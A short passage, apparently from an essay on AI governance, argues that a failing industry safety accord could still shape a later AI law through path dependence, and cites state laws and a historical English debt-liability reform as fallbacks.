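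*Institutions, History, and Development* also gives a reason to care about the details of arrangements that may not last. People who need a new institution tend to build it from the rules, organisations and expectations they already share, because new ones are hard to create. If Congress passes an AI safety law, it may well start from the accord's auditors and board committees because companies will already have them. The law could then have the same gaps as the accord, such as the lack of a common testing method. An arrangement that fails can therefore still have a lasting effect on its successors, even without an AGI to enforce it.

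An arrangement is also easier to revise if alternatives are in use while it still works. thezvi reports that Amodei regards his five principles for AI legislation as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. If a federal law stopped working, Congress could copy the rules of stricter states, although companies would have to follow several sets of rules in the meantime.

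England abolished collective liability for debt eight years before setting up a royal procedure to replace it. The employees who signed the July petition asked for the tools, although no one has yet agreed to use them. If AI efficiency triples every year, it would increase more than six-thousandfold over eight years without a working rule.
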